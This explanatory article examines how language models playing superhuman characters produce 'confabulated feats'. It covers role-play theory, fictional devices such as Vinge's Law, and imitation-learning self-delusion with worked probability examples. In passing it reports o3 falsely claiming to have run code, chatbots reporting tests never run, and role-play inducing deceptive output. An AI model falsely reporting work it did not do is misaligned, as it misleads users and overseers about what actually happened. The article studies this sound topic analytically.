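# Confabulated feats: what happens when language models play characters with superhuman abilities

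## What is a confabulated feat?

A confabulated feat is an achievement that a language model presents as done when nothing happened, or when what it produced does not work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting human text. That text includes many novels, comics and film scripts whose characters break into computers in seconds, see the future, or solve overnight problems nobody else could solve. The writers mostly can't do these things. They rely on authorial fiat, an author's power to make something true in a story by saying so. A model that has learned from their work can write the same sentences without having the abilities either. Confabulated feats also occur outside stories, for instance when a chatbot acting as an ordinary assistant reports the result of a test it never ran.

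Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play the world's best hacker and break into a bank. The chatbot replies "I'm in" and lists several accounts, including one for M. Okafor with $48,212.07 and one for a dental practice with $310,954.60. The chatbot has no connection to the bank or any other outside system, so it has only produced text.

We can distinguish the claim, the product and the effect. The claim here is "I'm in". The product is what the model wrote, in this case a list of balances that works as a prop in a scene but is worthless as bank data. The effect is what changed outside the conversation, which here is nothing. Similarly, a claimed ability is the skill a character has according to a text or prompt, while competence is the skill a system shows when somebody checks its output against the world, a proof checker or an answer key.

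### What would count as doing it

Instant hacking, perfect prediction and brilliant discovery are the feats that matter most here, and they need quite different evidence.

The effect of a hack is that the attacker gets into a system that should have kept them out. The system's owner can verify this by checking the logs for the entry and comparing the balances with the ledger. In a test, the owner can hide a secret string of characters on a practice server, and a hacker who comes back with the string got in. A convincing page of terminal output isn't proof, since anyone who has read enough terminal output can write some. If the hack is supposed to be instant, its timing has to be checked too.

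A prediction can only be checked after the event. The forecaster has to write it down beforehand and make it specific enough to turn out wrong. If the forecaster is a language model, the event also has to fall after the end of its training text, or the model may be reproducing the answer. One correct prediction is weak evidence, and even a streak can be luck. A person guessing coin flips gets ten in a row right about once in 1,024 tries, so a user who collects 1,024 sets of ten guesses can expect about one set to be all correct. No finite record can establish that a forecaster never misses, so a claim of perfect prediction has to be judged by how long the record is and how hard the questions were.

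Forecasts can also be judged on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is much easier to achieve than foresight. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every coin flip is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict how the coin will land. Fictional seers are certain of every prediction, so they are well calibrated only if they are never wrong.

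A mathematical discovery can consist entirely of text, so a model playing a genius could make a real one by writing a correct proof of an open problem. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof in a formal language, can settle whether the proof holds, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had already solved it. In the laboratory sciences, the text is only a proposal until an experiment confirms it. A model that can only produce text also could not break into a bank's computers on its own, even while playing a hacker.

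### How a model comes to write "I'm in"

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of chatbots as players of characters. It defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after the text so far, w₁ to wₙ. To generate a reply by next-token prediction, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit a vast body of human writing.

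The formula has no term for whether anybody entered a bank. "I'm in" is a likely continuation of a hacking scene because so many hacking scenes contain it. Sometimes the likely text is also the correct text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution, which a model can't predict well without some grasp of how to multiply. Nothing comparable constrains a made-up customer's bank balance, because the model has no ledger to check and thousands of figures fit the scene equally well.

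A model with only this first round of training is a base model. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on dialogues, so that it replies as a helpful assistant would. A persona prompt is an instruction that gives the model an identity, such as "you are a world-class mathematician". It changes the text the model continues but doesn't change the network itself.

What the further training rewards makes a large difference. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026 draft) lists three phases for current models: predicting large text collections, predicting high-quality sample dialogues, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and a reward signal from human raters, other models or users reshapes it. The two prediction phases are imitation learning, in which the system learns to produce what its demonstrators would produce, with no reward for results.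 Outcome training is the kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the attempt passing a check, such as code that has to run or an answer that has to match a key. Rewarding a rater's approval is different, because a rater who asked for a hacking scene may well give full marks to "I'm in" and a list of balances, while a check for the secret string on the practice server would give that reply zero.

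### Role-play, and how a chatbot says false things

Role-play means producing what a given character would say or do, whether or not a user has asked for it. Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea equally to the ordinary assistant and the hacker. Hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would. If the user steers the conversation in another direction, the character changes too. The novels, screenplays and news articles in the training text contain many characters the model can switch to.

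Their paper deals mainly with base models, and they say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects this picture. Marks and colleagues extend the picture to chat models. In their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They offer this as a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is.

Shanahan and colleagues then take three reasons why people say false things and carry them over to chatbots:

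- A chatbot can make things up, which they describe as natural for a model without further training.
- It can repeat an error in good faith. A model whose training text stops before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will name France as champions, because a well-informed person would have said so before that final.
- It can play a deceiver. Someone might prompt a model to act as a crooked car dealer, who misstates a car's age to the buyer who knows only its mileage, and its mileage to the buyer who knows only its age.

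None of this requires the model itself to have beliefs or intentions. The character has them, as a character in a play does.

Regenerating the answer helps tell the cases apart, because invented answers vary widely in meaning between attempts, while good-faith errors stay much the same. A deceiver's answer may also stay the same in one setting, but it has to change with what the listener knows, so an investigator can expose it by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

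On this test the bank balances are plainly made up, since twenty fresh attempts would almost certainly give twenty different lists. "I'm in" is a little harder to classify. It would probably come back nearly every time, which looks like a good-faith error, but the model is following a convention about how such scenes go rather than a mistaken record of a break-in. Because the genre determines the claim but not the details, we should expect a confabulated feat in role-play to show roughly this pattern, with the same boast each time and different particulars.

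The attempts have to be fresh. Within a single conversation, the model continues from text that already includes the first list, so a user who asks for the balances again will likely get the same figures, and the agreement isn't evidence about any bank. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with Twenty Questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reveal, a different object may appear that fits just as well. They note that a hidden scratchpad fixes this because the model can write the object down there. A model with hidden reasoning could also choose its bank balances in advance, but they would still be fictitious.

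*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) detects confabulations by regenerating answers and measuring how much their meaning varies. It uses the word "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method samples ten answers to a question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, entropy is zero if all ten answers fall into one group and reaches its maximum, log 10, if each falls into its own. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to flag doubtful answers but not to prove that any single one is wrong. The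 result also comes from older models such as Llama 2, and the method cannot catch an error that a model makes every time.

In "confabulated feat," "confabulated" has a broader meaning than in Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which covers only arbitrary errors. NIST, the US standards agency, applies "confabulation" to any erroneous or false content that a system confidently presents, including invented reasoning that appears to justify a wrong answer. A proof with the same gap on every attempt is not arbitrary, but it is still a confabulated feat if the model presents the problem as solved.

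### Why "lie" is usually the wrong word

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The bank scene doesn't meet this definition because the user asked for a hacker character, and nobody was trying to convince anyone that a real bank had lost its data. For the same reason, novelists aren't lying when they write fiction.

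There is some evidence that the condition about belief can apply to language models. If a model has no beliefs, as Shanahan and colleagues hold, then it can't assert anything against them. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes, which read from a network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. When a prompt had a model play a character whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle on the motion of the Earth, the model's output changed but its internal representation of truth barely did. If this carries over to feats, a model playing the hacker would still represent the break-in as false while it printed "I'm in". It may not carry over, because holding an outdated belief about astronomy is different from claiming to have just done something.

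Outside a story, the user may well believe the claim, and it can do as much harm as a lie. Marks and colleagues mention that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro when no story was in progress. Making things up is enough to explain this. A human programmer would have run the code on a laptop, and the model wrote what such a person might write. Self-delusion, in which a model mistakenly treats its own output as evidence about the world, can then prolong the error.

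"Lie" fits better when the prompt supplies a motive to mislead. For questions the model can answer correctly, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth) and the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent). The intent comes from the system prompt, which might order the model to mislead or cast it as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. By this definition, a false claim of testing would count as a lie if the persona prompt read "convince the client that you have tested their network". The plain hacker prompt supplies no such motive, and the balances could hardly count as lies in any case, since the model never had the true figures. Even when there is a motive, Smith and Chughtai (2025) think it unclear whether playing a deceptive character amounts to strategic deception, and they point out that role-play makes deceptive output much easier to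 induce.

Researchers disagree about whether everything a model does is role-play. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that it is "role-play all the way down", while Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally presupposes a performer with a mind. Berger and Dung think experiments could help settle this, for example by testing whether deceptive behaviour tracks the incentives a model faces or the character its context describes.

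Role-play can still have real effects. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do damage in character, and that a user who had sent real money to a real account would take little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role. If the hacker in the example had a network connection and working tools, "I'm in" could be true, and someone would have to check the bank's logs to find out.

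## How does fiction present abilities its authors lack?

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, quotes Vinge's account and states the rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, took from it. In Yudkowsky's phrasing, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

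One argument is that an author who wants to show how a much smarter person would think has to come up with those thoughts first, and anyone who can do that is already that smart. Arbital makes the same point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making those moves, but a weaker player may still be able to predict that it will win. Similarly, an author can decide that a genius succeeds without working out the genius's reasoning, and most plots depend much more on the success than on the reasoning.

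The law limits the quality of a character's thinking more than its speed. Arbital credits another science fiction writer, Larry Niven, with observing that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write.

### Keeping the work out of sight

The easiest solution is to say that a character is brilliant without showing it. *Informed Ability*, a page in the fan-written catalogue of storytelling conventions All The Tropes, defines its title as a skill that a story's characters keep mentioning but that never appears in practice. The page attributes this to writers being mostly experts in writing. They may not know how long an infantry division can fight before it needs supplies, or what sort of problem only a genius could solve, and a bad attempt to show the skill could be worse than none.

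A more careful writer shows the results of a character's work but not the work itself. A general gives orders over the radio, and the battle turns. A composer writes a hook for a singer, and a week later the song tops the charts. All The Tropes doesn't count these as informed abilities, because the story contains evidence of the skill. But the audience never hears the orders or the song, so nobody could learn to command an army or write a hit from them. Vinge advised keeping superhuman characters offstage, or writing about them as children or in disguise.

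Writers can get a similar effect by having the hero perform just out of view while everyone else marvels at the performance. They can also make the hero's opponents foolish. TV Tropes, a similar catalogue, gives the example of Thrawn, a brilliant tactician in the Star Wars novels. Most of his writers are not experts in tactics, so they have to keep his plans vague, let him win in some way that isn't tactical, or make the other side stupid.

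Writers use jargon and false precision to create the appearance of reasoning. In *Star Trek*, Mr Spock states the odds against the crew to several figures, as if he had calculated them. The NESS's *Spock vs Holmes* (2021) reports that the writer Julia Galef tallied his predictions for her book *The Scout Mindset* and found that the more confident he was, the less likely he was to be right. The scriptwriters wanted long odds for suspense but needed the crew to survive, so they kept making Spock wrong.

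Stories about superior minds often use these devices. According to *Intelligence*, an entry in the science fiction encyclopedia SFE, surprisingly little of the genre gives a good idea of how such a mind would work, and readers often have to take the intelligence on trust. The entry describes the leaps of logic in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* as frequently incomprehensible and apparently rather silly.

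### Doing the work slowly

Other devices show reasoning that the author has actually done. Most obviously, the author can research the subject. The author can also spend a month on a reply that the character gives immediately, or start with the answer and invent clues to fit it.

Arbital lists three ways around Vinge's Law from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, then have the character appear to improvise. An author can also choose only puzzles the character can solve. Finally, an author can declare that a good-sounding idea works, though many such ideas fail in real life. Yudkowsky thinks these methods give the character only somewhat more intelligence than the author put in as labour. The first two can leave the reader a sound argument to follow, but the third substitutes the author's decision for a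 real test of the idea.

Starting with a character of low intelligence also helps make later genius convincing. *Flowers for Algernon*, by Daniel Keyes, consists largely of the diaries of a man whose very low intelligence rises after an experimental treatment and then falls again. SFE describes its glimpse of genius as brief but surprisingly convincing.

### A Holmes deduction, built backwards

In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Arthur Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, Holmes meets Dr Watson and immediately remarks that he has been in Afghanistan. He explains later how he knew. An author can build a scene like this in five steps:

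1. Choose the answer. Watson is an army surgeon who took a bullet in Afghanistan and then fell seriously ill. Readers already know this, because Watson tells them in the opening pages.
2. Work out what such a man would look like. He has the manner of a doctor and the bearing of a soldier, a tanned face but pale wrists, a haggard look, and a left arm that he holds stiffly.
3. Have the detective notice those details, and leave out the many others that a real stranger would present.
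4. Run the argument in the other direction. A medical man with a military air must be an army doctor. His pale wrists show that the tan isn't his natural colour, so he has come from the tropics. His face suggests hardship and sickness, and his arm suggests a wound. Afghanistan would account for all of it.
5. Let Watson be astonished.

Whatever order Doyle worked in, he had an easier question to answer than Holmes did. Doyle had to know what a man back from Afghanistan might look like, while Holmes had to work out from a man's appearance where he had been. In probability notation, Doyle needed a high P(clues | Afghanistan) and Holmes needed a high P(Afghanistan | clues). The second also depends on what else could produce the same clues. British troops had recently fought in southern Africa as well, and an army doctor could have come home from there with a tan and a stiff arm. Holmes's inference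 is reasonable, but he is certain and correct because Doyle wrote the story that way.

There is still something to learn here. The NESS's writer took a medical-school course that compared Holmes's cases with clinical ones, and argues that what Holmes calls deduction is mostly inference to the most likely answer. From this scene and others like it, a reader could learn to:

- gather observations before settling on a theory;
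- look for an explanation that covers all of them, and then for a rival that covers them equally well;
- treat missing evidence as evidence, as Holmes does with the dog that didn't bark.

A reader could try this on strangers and ask them afterwards whether it worked. But readers can't learn from the stories how often it fails, because Doyle chose the cases.

### A hacking scene

Most people have probably watched a film scene like this invented one, in which a hacker has ten seconds to break into a bank.

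| In the scene | Device | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody gets past this bank's security," says her partner. "Except her." | Admiring witness | Anything she has broken into before |
| She types fast. "Rotating encryption. I'll have to spoof the mainframe." | Jargon | Which machine she is attacking, and whose identity she is faking |
| The film cuts to a guard in the corridor, then to a clock. | Cutting away | The break-in |
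| "I'm in." | Bare assertion | The software flaw or stolen password that let her in |
| Her partner stares at the screen. "That's impossible." | Admiring witness | A log or balance that somebody else could check |

The screenwriter could have written this scene without knowing anything about computer security. The character's line sounds like a plan because "spoof" is a real word for faking an identity and a mainframe is a real kind of computer, but nobody could carry it out. As in the Holmes scene, the writer started from the outcome, already knowing that the character would get in. Doyle then filled in the steps from the clues to the answer, whereas this scene never explains how the character gets in.

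A viewer could learn from it:

- that hackers in films type quickly, work against a clock and say "I'm in";
- a few technical words, without what they refer to;
- how to pass for a hacker among people who have seen the same films.

A language model trained on the script would have only the same words to learn from.

### What an author can't make true by saying so

An author can make a technique work in a story even if it wouldn't work in the real world. In *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*, the philosopher Kendall Walton (1994) imagines a medieval storyteller whose character recovers from a disease after bloodletting. We know that bloodletting doesn't work, but Walton thinks we may well accept that it cured the character in this story. Likewise, it can be true in a film that a hacker broke into a bank by spoofing the mainframe, though copying either technique in real life would be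 useless.

An author's power to decide what is true in a story has limits. Walton gives the example of a story that declares a feeble joke hilarious. The author can make it true that everyone at a party laughed, but we can read the joke and see that it isn't funny, so we tend to conclude that the narrator has a poor sense of humour.

Brian Weatherson offers an explanation in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004). Some claims can be true only because of more basic facts. A joke is funny because of its words and timing, and an act is right or wrong because of what somebody did and why. Weatherson's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* quotes in full, is that if a story deals with those basic facts, something about them must make the higher-level claim true in the story. The author can choose the basic facts but can't then attach any verdict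 they like. *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict* notes that Weatherson also finds this problem with shapes, mental states and epistemic evaluations, such as judgements about whether a belief is well supported.

Weatherson's principle helps explain why novelists benefit from not showing a fictional genius's work, although he wasn't writing about such characters. The principle applies only if the story deals with the basic facts. When a novelist writes only that a detective gave a brilliant argument, nothing in the book counts against the claim. Once the book includes the argument, its quality depends on its steps, which readers can judge.

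Philosophers disagree about how much an author can make true in a story just by saying so. Tamar Szabó Gendler wrote a story called "The Tower of Goldbach" in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. She argued that we can imagine even this by attending to one part of the story at a time, so impossibility can't be why we balk at other claims. Weatherson agrees with her on that point. Tang (2019) argues that she fails to refute that explanation, and Schwarz, in *Impossible Fictions*, finds the story unintelligible. Schwarz thinks that when a text contradicts itself, what is true in the fiction is some coherent revision of the text. For example, Doyle put Watson's war wound in different parts of his body in different stories, and we don't conclude that the wound moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kathleen Stock takes the opposite extreme and holds that a story's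 content is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine. On that view, a feeble joke could be hilarious in the story if the author intended readers to imagine that it was.

We don't need to settle this dispute for confabulated feats, because it is only about what is true in the story. Even if Gendler is right, five and seven still make twelve outside her story.

The same goes for proofs. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A novelist can write that a student proved it overnight, and in the novel this is true. Suppose the novelist also prints the student's proof, which is that a computer has checked every even number up to 400 trillion and found no exception, so there are none. According to Plus' *Gold for Goldbach* (2000), a computer had actually done this by 1998. But a larger even number might be an exception, so the argument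 is invalid, even if the world's best mathematicians applaud it in the novel.

The publisher Faber and Faber relied on this distinction when it promoted *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture*, Apostolos Doxiadis's novel about a man who devotes his life to the problem. Faber offered a million dollars to anyone who proved the conjecture within two years. The winner had to publish the proof in a respectable mathematical journal and have Faber's panel of experts approve it.

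How much an author can leave out also depends on the medium. TV Tropes quotes Orson Scott Card on why he made the prodigy in his story "Unaccompanied Sonata" a musician. Readers know that prose can only describe music, so he could write that people travelled thousands of miles to hear it and expect to be believed. He was reluctant to let anyone film the story because somebody would have to compose the music, and the audience would hear how good it was. A proof or computer program in a novel is more like music in a film, because the book can contain all of it, and a reader could type in the program and run it.

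### Skill the author had, or borrowed

Some fiction does contain methods that work. Doyle was a physician, and a writer for The NESS recognises a lot of clinical logic in Holmes. Doyle also believed in spiritualism and fell for the Cottingley fairies, a hoax that used faked photographs, so his detective was more sceptical than he was. This is a mild exception to Vinge's Law, because Doyle could give Holmes his best reasoning every time, even though he didn't always reason that well himself.

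Authors can borrow from experts too. A novelist who plays chess badly can copy a grandmaster's published game, so the fictional champion's moves are as good as the book claims. Filmmakers can do the same with hacking. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Trinity attacks a power station's computer with Nmap, a real program that lists the services a machine offers to a network. She finds a remote-login service and gets in through a flaw that security researchers had made public in 2001. A viewer who paused the film could learn the real method of finding out what software a machine runs and looking for a known weakness in it. In these cases the ability came from somebody who had it, so Vinge's Law holds strictly only if "author" includes everyone who contributed to the character.

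Readers still have to work out which parts are real. Stokke (2025) argues in *Fiction as a defeater* that a work's being fiction undercuts the beliefs we form from its statements, and that such a belief can amount to knowledge only if something else overcomes this. An argument printed in full is less exposed to the problem because readers can check the steps themselves. Trinity's attack takes up only a few lines on a screen, in a film where the hero can also fly, and viewers need some outside knowledge of computers to recognise that the attack is the realistic part.

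## Why does an imitator predict its own success?

In an invented example, a language model learns from thousands of stories about safecrackers, each with a line like "She turned the dial to 472, and the safe opened." Every combination from 000 to 999 appears equally often across the stories, and the safe always opens. No story explains how the safecracker found the number.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave that text probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. Even a perfect predictor can only give each possible combination a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss on the combination is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Its loss on "the safe opened" is almost zero, because those words always follow. More training could help the model memorise the combinations in stories it has already seen, but it can't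 reduce the loss on the combination in a new story, which contains no clue to the number.

A perfect predictor of these stories therefore picks a number at random and then writes that it worked. It predicts success 100% of the time, but its numbers would open a real safe with 1,000 equally likely combinations only 0.1% of the time.

Different training text would produce different behaviour. Suppose each story mentioned the owner's birthday in an earlier chapter, and the birthday was always the combination. The loss at the number would fall as the model learned to look for birthdays, and looking for birthdays might even open some real safes. Or suppose the model learned from the notebook of a locksmith who tried numbers at random and recorded every result, including the failures that storytellers usually leave out. Its loss at the number would still be 10 bits, but it would then predict "it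 stayed shut" with 99.9% probability.

The safecracking model is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of stories, but good calibration about text doesn't rule out false claims about safes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and argues that a base model that never made an error could not be calibrated.

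### How a boast changes the genre

Training text includes locksmiths' notebooks, bug reports and scientific papers full of failures, and a model continuing one of those would often predict failure. But a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, and a boast strongly suggests fiction.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the documents a prompt might belong to are fiction and 80% are technical reports. A character or author boasts of superhuman skill in 2% of the fiction and 0.01% of the reports. Then:

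P(fiction | boast) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0001) = 0.004 / 0.00408 ≈ 98%

Suppose that attempts succeed in 90% of the fiction and 10% of the reports, with or without a boast. Before the boast, a good predictor gives success a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. After it, the probability is about 88%. It rises because the boast shows that the model is probably continuing fiction, where attempts usually succeed, and not because the boast is evidence of anyone's skill.

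The result depends heavily on how rare boasts are outside fiction. Advertisements and CVs contain them too, and if 0.5% of the non-fiction did, the same boast would make the odds even.

A model that gets better at predicting text should come to behave roughly as if it used this formula, even if no part of the network contains it, because knowing the genre helps to predict the next word. There is some indirect evidence that models behave this way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote one-sentence news summaries under 22 personas and then judged whether summaries were its own. Its answers correlated with how uncertain its word-by-word predictions were when it read a summary as the ordinary Assistant rather than as the persona that wrote it (−0.88 across ten personas). The paper calls implicit Bayesian inference a plausible explanation,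 but its evidence is only correlational, and recognising an author is a different task from recognising a thriller.

### The prize and the frog

A model can make the safecracker's mistake even when its training text is entirely true. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. A model is then trained on records of the expert's games. The prize's location is a hidden variable, meaning that it influenced the recorded behaviour but is missing from the records.

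Call the box with the prize Θ, the box somebody opens A, and the outcome O, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The expert's games follow these rules:

- P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2
- P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(O = +1 | Θ = θ, A = a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying them gives the joint distribution, P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). Only two of the eight combinations occur. Either the prize is in box 1 and the expert opens box 1 and wins, or the same happens with box 2. Each has a probability of 1/2.

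Suppose first that the model only watches. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert then opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize must be:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) × P(Θ = 1) / P(A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

It therefore predicts a win with certainty, and it is right, because the expert knew where the prize was.

When the model itself plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so drawing a box from its prediction of the expert amounts to tossing a coin. If it draws box 1, the choice "A = 1" joins the record, and the model predicts the outcome with the same formula as before, getting P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and P(O = +1 | A = 1) = 1. If it had drawn box 2, the formula would have put the prize in box 2 with equal certainty. In this simplest form of self-delusion, the model predicts a win every time but wins only half the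 time.

To correct it, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention. Researchers on causality write this do(A = 1), meaning that something outside the expert's usual reasoning set A to 1. A coin toss can't depend on where the prize is, so the choice reveals nothing about it:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

The model then averages over both places the prize could be:

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = P(O = +1 | Θ = 1, A = 1) × 1/2 + P(O = +1 | Θ = 2, A = 1) × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

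This is the true chance. The model can still learn from what happens next, since finding a frog in box 1 would show that the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues say that one can learn only from the effects of one's actions, not from the actions themselves.

The zero in that calculation is the chance of winning with box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The expert never opens the wrong box, so a model that has only the records has never seen this case and needs information about it from elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues can remove the error through training if the expert is present. The model makes its own move, the game shows the real result, and the expert reveals the move they would have made, which the model then learns to predict. They describe the problem as open when the model has only the records.

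### Losing and becoming more certain

In a longer game, self-delusion can outweigh evidence of failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best, but plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know which machine is best imitates the expert for twenty rounds.

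Machine 1 was the best machine. When the model treated its own plays as if the expert had made them, only one of three runs found it. Another settled on machine 2, and the third played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. When the model treated its plays as interventions, it tried more machines early on, and all three runs ended up playing mostly machine 1.

Three runs of each kind are only a demonstration, but the probabilities explain the results. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The chance of that loss is 75% if machine 1 is the best and 25% if machine 3 is, so the odds in favour of machine 3 should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best (60% against 10%). A model that counts its own play as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, doubling them after a loss.

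Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language. In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. A correct calculation would not treat the model's words as evidence about hidden facts, but an ordinary language model treats all the text the same way. Their paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and returns to them even after the customer corrects it twice. If the prompt included the menu, the model's own guess would hardly affect its predictions, but with an uninformative prompt the guess may be the strongest evidence in the conversation.

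Once the hacker's "I'm in" appears in the text, the model is continuing a document in which somebody has hacked into a bank, so account balances are a natural thing to write next.

### A stock trader and a padlock

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a financial example. An expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. The records of these trades leave out what the trader saw and contain only two sequences, "buy, then profit" and "sell, then profit". If rises and falls are equally likely, a model trained on these records buys or sells with equal probability and predicts a profit either way, but half of its trades lose money.

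The analysis compares two averages over the hidden state, which here is whether the stock rises or falls. The model's prediction weights each direction by how often it accompanied a given action in the expert's records. The expert bought only before a rise, so the model gives "buy" a 100% chance of profit. The actual success rate of the model's own trades weights each direction by how often it occurs overall, which gives 50%.

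One remedy is to let the model trade, record whether each trade made money, and retrain it on those records. The model's choices were unrelated to the stock's direction, so "profit" follows "buy" only half the time, and the model learns to predict a 50% chance of profit. Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining removes the error in their setting, including for longer sequences of actions. The model doesn't need to be told what the expert saw, but the outcomes have to come from the market. If the model also wrote "profit" itself and then trained on that, every record would show a profit. Ortega and colleagues warn about this problem when a model's own text ends up in its later training data.

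Douglas and colleagues tried the remedy in a game similar to the safe example. A padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. Ten positions in the code are the same in every game, and the other five are random. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so they never have to search.

The researchers used a small Decision Transformer, a model that receives a desired result at the start of a sequence and predicts actions that would go with it. They then retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as such. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's probability that the padlock is about to open and the true probability. If the model is certain the padlock will open when the true chance is one in four, the divergence is about 1.39.

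| Training | Delusion measure | Success at finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Experts' games, then its own games with real outcomes | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining cut the delusion measure to about an eighth but barely helped the model open the padlock. The model had already learned the ten fixed positions from the experts' games, which explains most of its advantage over the model that learned from random play. It could not learn the five random positions by imitation. A model can thus learn how often it fails without getting much better at the task. These were small models playing simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work.

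### When an imitator expects too little

Imitation can also make a model too pessimistic. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of the later choices, and anything else loses.

Suppose the model learns from people who choose at random, and then a user asks it to play like a winner. Among the random players, one in eight picks three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model does too, two thirds of the time. Yet it would always win after starting with a diamond, because imitating winners means picking diamonds from there. The model starts with a diamond less often because most of the random players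 who did so went on to lose.

Retraining the model on its own winning games helps here too. The original model starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time, and repeatedly applying Douglas and colleagues' retraining rule raises this to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. They prove that such a process converges on the best available strategy if the original model gives every move a nonzero probability.

They also trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it to win, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, its average score when going first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. Its score when going second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had gone first in all the games used for retraining. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, but their theory only implies that it will vanish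 in the limit.

So imitation tends to make a model overconfident when the people in the record knew more than it does, and can make it underconfident when they played worse than it would.

### Copying people who know more

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made a related argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers collect demonstrations by human experts and train the model to give those demonstrations as high a probability as possible. Gao argues that the model then copies the experts' confidence, although that confidence depended on what the experts knew.

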